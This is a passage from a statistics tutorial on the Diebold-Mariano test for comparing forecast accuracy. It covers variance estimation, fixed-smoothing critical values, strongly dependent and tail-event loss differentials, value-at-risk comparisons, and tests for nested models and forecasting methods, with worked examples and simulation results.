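The differential is ε₁ₜ − ε₂ₜ, which doesn't drift. For instance, if the shared component is 5, 7, 6, 9, 12, 14 over six periods, the losses might be 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16 for one forecaster and 7, 9, 7, 12, 13, 17 for the other. Both losses more than double, but the differential stays between −2 and 1. Diebold thinks this is plausible in practice because forecasters have much of the same information and tend to be surprised by the same events.

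If a crisis multiplied both losses by ten instead of adding the same amount to each, it would also multiply the differential by ten, so the differential's variance would no longer be constant. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu's *Tests for equal forecast accuracy under heteroskedasticity* proposes two versions of the test for such cases, both of which estimate how the variance changes over time.

A different problem arises when the mean loss differential changes over time. Suppose one forecaster is better by 1 throughout the first half of the sample and worse by 1 throughout the second. The average differential is zero, which hides the fact that each forecaster was better in one half. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that such changes make the estimated long-run variance far too large, because the estimator counts shifts in the mean as noise. In large samples, the test then almost never rejects a true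 hypothesis of equal average accuracy, and it may also miss some real differences.

Diebold concedes that no economic series is exactly stationary, and treats the assumption as an approximation to check. The simplest check is to plot the differential over time, which may show a trend, a sudden shift or a few periods that dominate the average. Diebold also recommends examining the autocorrelations and the spectrum, which shows how much of the variation comes from slow movements and how much from fast ones. Autocorrelations that fade very slowly suggest drift. Formal tests exist for trends, structural breaks and unit roots (a form of drift in which the effect of a shock never fades). Differentials that shift between two levels, as they might between booms and recessions, can still be stationary if the shifts follow a stable pattern.

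These checks are also unreliable with little data. In the eight-period example, the estimated autocorrelation at lag 1 is −0.5, but an estimate from eight independent observations has a standard error of about 0.35, so the figure is compatible with no autocorrelation.

### A survey of forecasters against a simple model

*Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Stark, 2010) compared the survey's forecasts of US output growth from 1985 to 2007 with those of several simple models. One was an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past values. Stark re-estimated it every quarter on the previous 60, using only the figures available when the survey took place. Shin and Schor later repeated the comparison with 90 quarterly observations and obtained nearly the same p-values.

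The next table shows their results, using the first official estimate of growth as the outcome. The loss differentials and intervals are approximations calculated from the published errors and p-values. For example, a p-value of 0.020 corresponds to a statistic of 2.33, so the standard error is the differential divided by 2.33.

| Forecast for | Survey's root mean squared error | Ratio to autoregression | p-value | Difference in mean squared error | 95% interval |
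|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 1.40 | 0.806 | 0.020 | −1.06 | −1.95 to −0.17 |
| One quarter ahead | 1.65 | 0.925 | 0.443 | −0.46 | −1.63 to 0.71 |
| Four quarters ahead | 1.76 | 0.981 | 0.711 | −0.12 | −0.76 to 0.52 |

For the current quarter, the survey's root mean squared error was 19% lower than the autoregression's, and the difference is significant at the 5% level. But the interval is wide, and the true gain could be less than a fifth of the observed one or almost twice as large.

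This result also depends on which output figures count as the outcome, because the government revises them for years. When Stark used the values published one quarter after the first estimate, the ratio rose to 0.878 and the p-value to 0.076. With the figures available in 2010, the ratio was 0.911 and the p-value 0.168. The survey was still more accurate, but by less, and the evidence for a difference was weaker.

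A significant difference also does not mean that the forecasters have a better method, because they answer in the middle of the quarter, when they have already seen some monthly data that the autoregression does not use. Stark could measure this effect for unemployment. The survey's error for the current quarter was 0.600 times the autoregression's, but 0.853 times that of a model that included the latest monthly figures.

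As in Vivalt's comparisons, a larger gain can be less statistically significant. In Stark's results for inflation, the survey's error for the current quarter was 0.793 times that of an autoregression, with a p-value of 0.006. Four quarters ahead, the ratio was 0.740, a larger gain, but the p-value was 0.065.

### Why failing to reject does not show equality

One quarter ahead, the survey's error for output growth was 7.5% lower than the autoregression's, with a p-value of 0.443. The interval runs from −1.63 to 0.71, so the data are compatible with anything from a large advantage for the survey to a moderate advantage for the autoregression. The interval includes zero, but it also includes −1.06, the survey's gain for the current quarter, so the result does not show that the two are equally accurate.

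If the true differential were the observed −0.46, a test with this standard error would detect it only about 12% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 1,200 quarters, or 300 years, of data, even if the economy and the forecasters stayed the same.

Concluding that the survey's advantage is smaller one quarter ahead than for the current quarter would require a test of the difference between the two gains, which the table doesn't include. It isn't enough that one p-value is below 0.05 and the other is not.

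Four quarters ahead, the p-value is also high, but the evidence is more informative because the interval of −0.76 to 0.52 excludes a gain as large as 1.06. To argue that two forecasts are about equally good, a researcher can decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the interval excludes all differences of that size or larger. If only differences of 1 or more mattered, the results four quarters ahead would support the claim, unlike those one quarter ahead.

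Researchers still often report a failure to reject as a finding of no difference. In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) asked whether models of US inflation do worse with economic data as first published than with the revised data that most studies use. They made 36 model comparisons at horizons of 3, 6 and 12 months and described the differences as generally small and "statistically indistinguishable from zero". The small estimates are some evidence that revisions matter little for accuracy, but the p-values can't show how large a difference the data rule out. The 204 monthly forecasts at the 12-month horizon span only 17 years, and their errors overlap heavily. A confidence interval for each differential would show whether the data exclude a difference large enough to matter to a forecaster.

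## When is the Diebold-Mariano p-value wrong?

The Diebold-Mariano p-value can be wrong when the record is short and the forecasts overlap, because the standard error is then hard to estimate reliably. Confidence intervals have the same weakness. The p-value can also be wrong when the loss differential changes too slowly relative to the length of the record, or when a few rare events determine the result of the comparison.

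### Estimating the long-run variance

The original test gives full weight to every autocovariance up to lag h − 1, so its variance estimate can be zero or negative. For models A and B, the estimate was 0 at two steps ahead and would be −0.25 at four, so the test statistic can't be computed at either horizon.

Bartlett weights prevent negative estimates. They fall in a straight line from 1 at lag 0 to 0 at lag M, where M is called the bandwidth:

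ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2[(1 − 1/M)γ̂₁ + (1 − 2/M)γ̂₂ + … ].

With M = 2, lag 1 has a weight of one half, and the estimate for models A and B is 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 × (−0.25) = 0.25. The estimate can't be negative because it also equals a sum of squares divided by M × n. The numbers squared are the sums of the deviations from the average in every run of M neighbouring periods, including runs that extend past either end of the data. Here the squares add up to 4, and 4/(2 × 8) = 0.25.

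The standard error is now √(0.25/8) = 0.18 and the statistic is −5.7, compared with −4.0 for one-step forecasts. The whole change comes from one autocovariance, and any estimate of it from eight observations is very imprecise. A p-value from the normal distribution ignores this imprecision, because it is calculated as if the standard error were known.

A short bandwidth leaves out real dependence, but lengthening it adds more autocovariances, each with its own estimation error. A common rule by Newey and West sets the bandwidth M to 4(n/100)^(2/9), rounded up, which gives 4 for any sample of 28 to 100 observations. The differentials of twelve-step forecasts can be correlated up to lag 11 or beyond, but a bandwidth of 4 ignores everything after lag 3.

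### Critical values for a noisy standard error

Fixed-smoothing inference uses a longer bandwidth and adjusts the critical values to match. The usual theory assumes that the bandwidth becomes a negligible fraction of the sample as the sample grows, so the estimation error in the variance disappears and the statistic has a normal distribution. Fixed-b theory instead assumes that the bandwidth stays a constant fraction of the sample, b = M/n. The estimation error then remains however large the sample is, and the statistic follows a wider distribution that accounts for it, just as Student's t-distribution accounts for estimation error in the ordinary standard error.

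Shin and Schor include this test in ForeComp, their package for the statistical language R. Its default bandwidth is 1.3√n, rounded up. With Bartlett weights, the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5% level is approximately

1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³.

For 40 observations, M is 9 and b is 0.225, so the critical value is 2.64 instead of 1.96.

A second version, the equal-weighted cosine estimator, uses no autocovariances. It calculates B weighted sums of the differentials,

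λ̂ⱼ = √(2/n) × Σ dₜ cos[πj(t − ½)/n], for j = 1, …, B,

and estimates the long-run variance by the average of their squares. The weights in the first sum run from about 1 at the start of the record to about −1 at the end, so this sum is large if early differentials differ from late ones. The second sum compares the two ends of the record with the middle, and later sums pick up faster movements. When neighbouring differentials resemble each other, these slow movements are larger than they would be in independent data, and they are what makes the average less certain. The statistic approximately follows a t-distribution with B degrees of freedom, where B is 0.4n^(2/3), rounded down.

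| Observations | Bartlett bandwidth M | Fixed-b critical value | Cosine sums B | Critical value from the t-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 2.64 | 4 | 2.78 |
| 75 | 12 | 2.44 | 7 | 2.36 |
| 200 | 19 | 2.25 | 13 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2.09 | 40 | 2.02 |

The eight-period example shows how much the critical values matter. The rule allows only one cosine sum, which happens to be 0.04, so the estimated long-run variance is 0.002 and the statistic is −67. A t-distribution with one degree of freedom has such heavy tails that the p-value is still 0.0095, close to the 0.007 from the corrected one-step test. The normal distribution would have given a p-value of practically zero.

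### How often each version rejects a true hypothesis

Shin and Schor compared the versions in simulations, with 5,000 data sets for each combination of settings. In their main design, one forecaster always predicts zero and the other predicts the average of the latest R observations, where R is between 25 and 175. They chose a nonzero true mean for the target so that the first forecaster's bias adds exactly as much to expected loss as the second's estimation error, which gives the two equal predictive ability. Successive rolling averages share most of their observations, so the differential can be correlated up to lag R − 1 even when the forecast horizon is short.

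The table gives the percentage of samples in which each version rejected this true hypothesis at the nominal 5% level.

| Version | 75 observations, h = 1 | 75 observations, h = 12 | 1,000 observations, h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| With the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction | 4.2 | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Bartlett, short bandwidth, normal critical values | 5.9 | 12.7 | 5.5 |
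| Bartlett, long bandwidth, normal critical values | 9.9 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| Bartlett, long bandwidth, fixed-b critical values | 4.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Equal-weighted cosine | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

For forecasts twelve steps ahead with 75 observations, the original test rejects a true null hypothesis more than three times as often as its nominal size, and the usual small-sample correction removes only about half of the excess. The two long-bandwidth Bartlett versions use the same test statistic, so the difference between their rejection rates of 11.8% and 5.2% comes entirely from the critical values. A longer bandwidth without new critical values can make the size distortion worse, as the column for one-step forecasts shows.

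In a second design, the differential was correlated only up to lag h − 1, as the original test assumes. The test still rejected in 15.5% of samples at h = 12, so omitted dependence can't be the main problem. Estimating eleven autocovariances from 75 observations is difficult enough to cause over-rejection by itself. Fixed-smoothing tests could also reject too often in this design. With 1,000 observations and one-step forecasts, the fixed-b version rejected in 6.8% of samples, compared with 4.9% for the original test.

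Shin and Schor also measured power, after setting each test's critical value so that it rejected a true hypothesis in exactly 5% of samples, which is possible only in a simulation, where the truth is known. They made the second forecaster worse by shortening its rolling average to 25 observations. The original, Bartlett and cosine versions detected the difference in only 9% to 13% of samples with 75 one-step forecasts, and in 75% to 81% with 1,000. The fixed-smoothing versions were at least as powerful as the original test at this horizon, so their protection against false rejections came with little loss of power.

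### An example with 40 quarters

The choice of version can change the conclusion for real forecasts. Shin and Schor compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters' predictions of current-quarter output growth with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016.

| Version | Statistic | 5% critical value | Rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| With the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
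| Bartlett, short bandwidth, normal critical values | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Bartlett, long bandwidth, fixed-b critical values | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Equal-weighted cosine | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |

The p-value is 0.005 for the original test and 0.14 for the cosine version. Shin and Schor recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing results when the versions disagree, and suggest that the standard tests' rejections may be due to their excessive size.

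Even so, the survey may well have been better. Over the 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, the original statistic is 4.85 and a fixed-smoothing statistic is 5.21, both far beyond their critical values. If the survey's advantage lasted into the final decade, the original test's conclusion for that decade was correct, although its p-value overstated the evidence, and the fixed-smoothing tests lacked the power to detect the difference in 40 quarters.

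The result also depends on the bandwidth within the fixed-b version. In this example the test rejects with bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3 but not with any longer one. At 4 the statistic is 2.24, just below the critical value of 2.26. ForeComp can plot the decision for each bandwidth, together with simulated estimates of the size distortion and the loss of power. For unemployment forecasts four quarters ahead between 1987 and 1996, the test rejects at every bandwidth in the plot, so the choice doesn't affect the decision. For 1997 to 2006 it rejects only at a bandwidth of 1, which ignores autocorrelation.

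### When a longer bandwidth does harm

Fixed-smoothing inference assumes that the differential is stationary. *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (Casini, Deng and Perron, 2021) argues that long bandwidths do particularly badly when this assumption fails. The paper shows that a shift in the mean adds roughly the same positive amount to the estimated autocovariance at every lag, so the more lags the estimator includes, the more it overstates the long-run variance.

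Suppose that over 400 periods the expected differential is −1.4 in the first half and 0.6 in the second, with independent noise of variance 4. The first forecaster's average advantage is 0.4, and its correct standard error is √(4/400) = 0.10, so the statistic should be about −4. The shift in the mean adds about 1 to each estimated autocovariance, so with a Newey-West bandwidth of 6, the estimated long-run variance is about 10 instead of 4, and the statistic is about −2.5. With a bandwidth of 26, the estimate is about 28 and the statistic is about −1.5, which is not significant even by the normal critical value.

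Autocovariance estimates can also be too large when the mean is constant. Casini and colleagues simulated a series of 200 observations with a true mean of zero throughout, but with strong autocorrelation in the first 20 periods and little afterwards. The first 20 values happened to average 1.27, and the estimated autocovariances for the whole series were much too large. Outliers can have a similar effect.

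They prefer a double-kernel estimator, which calculates autocovariances within short stretches of the record, using deviations from each stretch's own average, and then averages them over time. A shift in the average between stretches therefore no longer counts as noise. The extra smoothing can make the normal distribution a slightly worse approximation to the test statistic's distribution when the null hypothesis is true. Removing most of the autocorrelation first brings the test's false rejection rate closer to its nominal level.

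### Strongly dependent differentials

Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the Diebold-Mariano test can be unreliable when a new forecasting method is compared with a naive benchmark, as is usually advised. A naive forecast such as a constant may be too high for years and then too low for years, which makes the loss differential highly autocorrelated. As this dependence increases, the test first loses power and eventually also rejects true null hypotheses too often.

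They showed this by simulating a target equal to a constant plus a predictor plus noise. One forecaster uses only the predictor, and the other uses only the constant. In one set of simulations the two had the same expected squared error, and in another the first forecaster's was lower by 1. The next table gives rejection rates for 100 observations, using Bartlett weights with a bandwidth of 10 and fixed-b critical values.

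| Autocorrelation of the predictor | Rejections when the forecasts are equally good | Rejections when the first is better by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 82.6% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 23.7% |
| 0.85 | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.95 | 30.9% | 26.6% |
| 0.99 | 64.5% | 64.1% |

From 0.85 onwards, the test rejects no more often when there is a real difference than when there is none, so a rejection is not evidence of a difference. Part of the loss of power comes from the design, because a more persistent predictor also varies more, which makes a difference of 1 smaller relative to the noise.

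The table shows the autocorrelation of the predictor, but an evaluator can measure only that of the differential. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Coroneo and Iacone (2021) set the differential's autocorrelation directly. With 100 observations, an autocorrelation of 0.75 and a different fixed-smoothing test, they rejected a true null hypothesis 7.9% of the time and a false one 69.4% of the time. These rates were 18.2% and 36.7% at an autocorrelation of 0.9, and 67.3% and 67.8% at 0.99. An autocorrelation that is harmless with 5,000 observations may make the test unreliable with 50.

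Coroneo and Iacone's real example compares forecasts of euro-area inflation over the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. One quarter ahead, an autoregression had a mean squared error of 0.135, while a constant forecast of 2%, the inflation target, had one of 1.418. But the loss differential had an autocorrelation of 0.86 from one quarter to the next. Using an estimator based on the slowest movements in the data, they obtained statistics from 2.1 to 4.2, depending on the bandwidth. With the two bandwidths that allow for the most dependence, the test did not reject equal accuracy at the 5% level. A Bartlett version with every available lag narrowly rejected it, with a statistic of 4.82 against a critical value of 4.81.

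A poor benchmark can thus be harder to beat in this test than a good one, which Coroneo and Iacone call a "perverse and undesirable feature". They recommend first examining the dependence of the differential, for example with a unit root test, and treating the Diebold-Mariano result with caution if that test can't reject a unit root. In their own data, the unit root test failed to reject for nearly all the differentials, and they suspect that for the forecast errors this reflects low power more than true unit roots. With 44 observations, a failure to reject is a reason for caution but doesn't establish that the differential has a unit root. They don't offer a replacement test, and the methods they cite that require no assumption about dependence need bounded losses or larger samples than macroeconomists usually have.

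### When rare events decide the comparison

The p-value can be badly wrong even when the differentials are independent. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, explains why for forecasts of rare events, such as 99% prediction intervals. The usual loss for an interval is its width plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses it, where α is the intended share of misses. For a 99% interval, α is 0.01, so the penalty is 200 times the distance.

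Suppose one forecaster always gives the interval from −2 to 2 and another always gives −3 to 3. When the outcome falls inside both, their losses are the widths, 4 and 6, and the differential is −2. We know this number in advance, so such a day provides no information about which forecaster is better. If the outcome is 2.5, the losses are 104 and 6 and the differential is 98. If this happens on 2% of days and the outcome falls inside both intervals on the rest, the expected differential is 0.98 × (−2) + 0.02 × 98 = 0, so the forecasters are equally good.

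In 250 days there should be five misses, but the actual number varies.

| Misses in 250 days | Average differential | Standard error | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | 0.40 | −4.0 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.56 | −2.1 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0.69 | −1.2 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.89 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.24 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 1.35 | 2.1 |

The narrower interval comes out significantly better when there are two misses or fewer, which happens in about 12% of samples but should happen in only 2.5%. The wider interval comes out significantly better only when there are twelve misses or more, which happens in about 0.5% of samples. The two rates differ because misses raise both the average differential and its standard error. With few misses, the narrower interval looks good and the estimate also looks precise.

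Coelho found the same pattern in simulations with two equally good 99% intervals and 250 observations. The test favoured the narrower interval in 12.0% of samples when the outcomes were normally distributed, and in 18.6% when they had heavier tails and changing volatility. The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction reduced these rates only to 11.9% and 18.4%, and a fixed-smoothing test to 10.8% and 17.4%. Both methods correct for uncertainty about the variance, but the problem here is that the loss differences are skewed. On most days one forecaster has a slightly lower loss, and on a few days the other has a much lower one.

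A bootstrap-t test did much better, with rates of 0.8% and 6.4%. It resamples the differentials many times and calculates how far each resample's average lies from the original average, measured in that resample's own standard errors. The test takes its critical values from the distribution of these distances instead of the normal distribution, so the critical values can be further from zero on one side than on the other. The 6.4% rate is still too high, but that case had only four expected misses.

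The effective sample size is therefore the number of misses. Coelho proves that, for some pairs of forecasts, every test needs a minimum number of misses, and that this minimum barely changes as α gets smaller. Comparing 99% intervals therefore takes about 20 times as many observations as comparing 80% intervals. In the simulations, the ordinary test wrongly favoured the narrower interval at more than twice the nominal rate in every case with fewer than 25 expected misses, and in some heavy-tailed cases with up to 63. It worked well when there were plenty of misses.

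### Evidence from financial risk forecasts

Banks and regulators regularly compare forecasts of value-at-risk and expected shortfall. Value-at-risk is a loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 2.5%, and expected shortfall is the average loss on those days. Coelho compared six models of both measures for seven stock indices, using data from January 2000 to September 2026, and applied the Diebold-Mariano test to separate windows of 250 days. The median window had nine days on which the loss exceeded at least one of the two value-at-risk forecasts being compared.

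At the 2.5% level, 18% of the tests were significant, and 73% of the significant results favoured the less conservative model, the one that predicted smaller losses. Coelho compared each significant result with the average loss differential on all the other days for that index. The two had opposite signs for 18.4% of the results favouring the less conservative model and 6.9% of those favouring the more conservative one.

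These rates are less precise than they would be from 2,130 independent tests, because the windows for different indices overlap in time and the pairs of models share the same returns. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rates, which allows for this dependence, runs from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points. Bootstrap-t critical values brought the rates closer, to 12.9% and 9.5%.

Comparing forecasts of expected shortfall is also difficult because a very small chance of an enormous loss could make the less conservative forecast worse, and no sample of ordinary length would reveal it. Coelho proves that no test can establish that the less conservative forecast is better without assuming some limit on how bad losses can get.

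Bauer measured how often the test gets the direction wrong. In one simulation the true distribution of returns has heavier tails than the normal distribution. For a portfolio of $1 million, the correct 1% value-at-risk is a loss of $26,147, while a model that assumes normality predicts $22,995. When volatility also changes over time, the test rejected equal accuracy at these rates:

| Days | In favour of the correct model | In favour of the wrong model |
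|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| 500 | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 2,500 | 8.6% | 0.8% |

With a year of data, a significant result was about 20 times as likely to favour the wrong model as the correct one. Even with ten years of data, the test had little power. It performed much better for losses that occur on 10% of days, favouring the correct model in 27% of samples after one year and 73% after ten.

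Bauer also considered a bank that deliberately understates its risk by reporting its 2.5% value-at-risk as the 1% figure. In a simpler simulation with constant volatility, the test detected this in 5% of samples with one year of data and in 37% with four years.

The model confidence set, which is meant to contain the best model with a chosen probability, has the same weakness because it also relies on average loss differentials. Bauer applied it at the 75% confidence level to five models of the 1% value-at-risk. With 251 days of very heavy-tailed returns, the procedure removed the true model in 22% of simulations and a worse model, identical except that it assumed normal shocks, in only 2%. The set still contained the best model about as often as it should, but a model's removal was poor evidence against it. This reversal disappeared with ten years of data. For the 10% value-at-risk, it was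 already absent with one year of data, when the procedure removed the worse model in 60% of simulations and the true one in 6%.

Bauer therefore warns against both normal and bootstrapped critical values in short samples. This doesn't necessarily contradict Coelho's recommendation of the bootstrap-t, because Bauer used the bootstrap to estimate the variance in the two-model tests, which doesn't correct the statistic's skewness. Bauer adds that many short samples don't represent the process that generated them, and Coelho notes that the bootstrap-t has no guarantee in finite samples.

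### Choosing a version of the test

An evaluator can use these results to choose a version before looking at any p-value.

1. Plot the loss differential over time. If its level clearly shifts, report the average for each stretch as well as the overall average, and consider an estimator that allows for the change. A long bandwidth could hide a real difference.
2. Count the periods that carry information. For intervals and value-at-risk, these are the periods in which the outcome falls outside at least one forecast. With fewer than about 25, or about 60 if the outcomes have heavy tails, use bootstrap-t critical values and resample blocks of neighbouring periods if the differentials are dependent. With only four or five, don't rank the forecasts.
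3. Look at the autocorrelations of the differential. If the first is around 0.9 or higher and there are only 50 or 100 observations, none of these versions is reliable. More data or a less naive benchmark may help.
4. In other cases, use the fixed-b or the cosine version with its default bandwidth, especially if the sample is short or the forecasts look several steps ahead. For one-step forecasts with little autocorrelation, the original test with the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction is usually adequate.
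5. Repeat the test with shorter and longer bandwidths, and report whether the decision changes. If it does, describe the evidence as inconclusive instead of choosing the bandwidth that gives the preferred answer.

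## Does the result hold for the forecasts or for the models that made them?

The Diebold-Mariano test compares two series of forecasts, but researchers often use it to draw conclusions about the models that produced them, for example that one describes the economy better or will keep forecasting better. These are different hypotheses, and the same data can support one and contradict another.

### Three hypotheses in one example

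Suppose a monthly quantity is independent from month to month, with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1. One model always forecasts zero. The other forecasts the mean, which an analyst estimates from 25 months of data. The estimate has a standard error of 0.2, so it could easily be 0.5.

If the analyst estimates the mean once and then forecasts 0.5 every month, the Diebold-Mariano test compares a constant forecast of 0 with a constant forecast of 0.5. Their expected squared errors are 1 + 0.2² = 1.04 and 1 + 0.3² = 1.09, so zero is the better forecast.

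Kenneth West developed the theory in 1996 for a different hypothesis, which is about the models' expected losses at the coefficient values that the estimates would approach with unlimited data (Mayer, Liu and Dang, 2016, *Improving the Power of the Diebold-Mariano Test for Least Squares Predictions*). In the example, the coefficient estimate would approach 0.2, so the second model has an expected loss of 1.00 and is better by 0.04. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, call this accuracy at the population level and distinguish it from accuracy in the finite sample, which depends on the estimated coefficients.

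*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003; published in *Econometrica* in 2006) compares whole forecasting methods. A method includes the model, the way of estimating its coefficients and the length of the estimation window. If the analyst re-estimates the mean every month from the latest 25 months, estimation error adds 1/25 = 0.04 to the expected loss of 1.00. Both methods then have an expected loss of 1.04, so the hypothesis of equal predictive ability is true.

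| What the hypothesis compares | Forecasts | Expected losses | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecasts as issued | 0 and 0.5 | 1.04 and 1.09 | Zero |
| The models at their true parameter values | 0 and 0.2 | 1.04 and 1.00 | The mean |
| The whole methods | 0 and the latest 25-month average | 1.04 and 1.04 | Neither |

With a window of 100 months, estimation error adds only 0.01, and the second method is better by 0.03. Giacomini and White argue that a forecaster choosing a method for future use should care about this kind of comparison, because nobody can forecast with the true coefficients.

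The ordinary test statistic can also be used to test West's hypothesis when neither model is a special case of the other and both are estimated by least squares. Mayer and colleagues show that, in this case, estimation error doesn't affect the large-sample variance of the average differential in squared error. Least squares estimates the coefficients that minimise expected squared error, and near that minimum a small error in a coefficient hardly changes the expected loss.

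### Why nested models break the normal approximation

Two models are nested if setting some of the larger model's coefficients to zero gives the smaller one. For instance, setting the mean model's only coefficient to zero gives the zero forecast. Researchers often compare nested models to find out whether a new predictor improves an existing model. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, give the example of stock returns, where the smaller model assumes a constant expected return and the larger one adds a predictor such as the dividend-price ratio.

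At their true parameter values, nested models have equal expected squared error only if they make identical forecasts. In *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove a similar result for other targets and losses: extra information lowers the expected loss of a correctly specified forecast unless it leaves the forecast unchanged. So for nested models, West's hypothesis of equal predictive ability means that the extra predictor is useless.

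But if the predictor is useless, its estimated coefficient approaches zero as the estimation sample grows. The two forecasts converge, so the loss differential approaches zero in every period, and so does its variance. The numerator and denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic then both approach zero, and their ratio needn't be normally distributed even in very large samples. Its distribution depends on how many coefficients the larger model adds, how long the estimation and test periods are, and whether the estimation window is rolling or expanding.

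In any sample the estimated coefficient isn't exactly zero, so it adds noise to the larger model's forecasts. If the true mean in the example were zero, the mean model would have an expected loss of 1.04 and the zero forecast 1.00. The average differential would therefore tend to favour the smaller model, and a one-sided test for an improvement would hardly ever reject. Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations with one-step forecasts. When they applied normal critical values to the unadjusted differential, a test that should have rejected a true hypothesis 10% of the time had a median rejection rate below 1%. A test that rejects so rarely will also miss many useful predictors.

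### The Clark-West adjustment

Let f₁ and f₂ be the forecasts of the smaller and larger models, and e₁ and e₂ their errors. Since e₂ = e₁ − (f₂ − f₁), the loss differential is

e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(f₂ − f₁) − (f₂ − f₁)².

If the extra predictor is useless, it can't help to predict the smaller model's error, so the first term should average about zero. The second term is negative whenever the forecasts differ. Clark and West therefore add back the squared gap between the forecasts and test whether the average of

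e₁² − e₂² + (f₂ − f₁)² = 2e₁(f₂ − f₁)

is greater than zero.

Suppose the mean is 2 in each of two periods. The smaller model forecasts it correctly, but estimation error moves the larger model's forecast to 2.5. The outcomes are 3 and 1. The smaller model's losses are 1 and 1 and the larger model's are 0.25 and 2.25, so the average differential is −0.25. Adding back the squared gap between the forecasts, 0.25, brings it to zero.

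The evaluator runs the test by regressing the adjusted differential on a constant and comparing the t-statistic with 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, or 1.282 at the 10% level. Forecasts several steps ahead need a standard error that allows for autocorrelation. The adjusted statistic isn't exactly normal, and Clark and West say they have no formal proof that these critical values are safe. They rely on 400 sets of simulated critical values, which imply that a nominal 10% test has a true size between 5% and 10%, apart from a few negligible exceptions. In their own simulations, the median size was about 8% for the 10% test and 4% for the 5% test.

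The adjustment also changes what a rejection means. The next table gives expected values for the zero forecast and the 25-month average. Positive numbers favour the mean model.

| True mean | At true parameter values | Whole methods | Clark-West adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

With a true mean of 0.1, the 25-month average is a worse forecast than zero, but a Clark-West test with enough data would still reject in favour of the mean model. The test checks whether the extra coefficient is zero, and a nonzero coefficient can be too small for an estimate from 25 observations to improve the forecast.

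Clark and West note that the adjusted statistic can also be interpreted as a test for encompassing, meaning that the larger model's forecast adds nothing useful to the smaller model's, although they prefer their own interpretation. When the true mean is 0.1, the best combination gives the 25-month average a weight of 20% and has an expected loss of 1.008, slightly below the zero forecast's 1.010. A significant Clark-West result can therefore be a reason to combine two forecasts even when the larger model's forecast is worse by itself.

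### Testing whole methods

Giacomini and White avoid vanishing variance by keeping the estimation window at a fixed length while the number of forecasts grows. The estimation error never disappears, so nested models still make different forecasts and the normal approximation can apply. Their theory therefore excludes expanding windows.

*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence* (McCracken, 2019) shows that a fixed window length isn't enough. The published theory also covers an analyst who estimates the coefficients once and never updates them. If the true mean is 0.2 and the window has 25 months, the zero forecast and the estimated mean have equal expected loss, averaged over all the estimates the analyst might have obtained. But any one record contains only one estimate. With an estimate of 0.5, the zero forecast is better by 0.05 in every later month, and with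 an estimate of 0.2 it is worse by 0.04. Adding forecasts only makes the measured loss difference for that particular estimate more precise, so the test eventually rejects a true hypothesis about the method. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020), published in *Econometrica*, gives a counterexample of this kind.

The dependence that causes this failure is very hard to detect because the loss differential's autocorrelation is only 0.01, but it is the same at every lag. With 1,000 forecasts, this makes the correct standard error 3.3 times the one that assumes independence. The differential is covariance stationary, so McCracken thinks the example refutes Diebold's claim that this condition is sufficient for the test. Diebold and Lopez also require the autocovariances to fade quickly, which rules the example out. The rejection is also correct for someone who only wants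 to compare the issued forecasts, 0 and 0.5.

A rolling window solves the main problem, because the estimate keeps changing and its errors average out. In McCracken's simulations with rolling windows, tests of one-step forecasts rejected a true null hypothesis in 3% to 7% of samples, or up to 9% with only 25 forecasts. At longer horizons, the rate reached 20% in small samples.

Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, propose a test that avoids estimating the long-run variance. They divide the record into blocks, average the differential in each and apply an ordinary t-test to the block averages. In one simulation with skewed errors, a 10-month window and 200 forecasts, the Diebold-Mariano test rejected a true hypothesis in 14.5% of samples and the block test, with two blocks, in 5.1%. But a t-test on two numbers has a critical value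 of 12.7, so it rejects only if the two averages have the same sign and the smaller is at least 85% of the larger in magnitude. The two-block test therefore probably misses many real differences, but these simulations did not measure how often.

### Can two methods be equally good given what is known?

Giacomini and White's main hypothesis is stricter than equal average loss. It requires the expected loss differential to be zero in every period, given the information available when the forecasters make their predictions. If the hypothesis holds, nobody can use that information to predict which method will do better next time.

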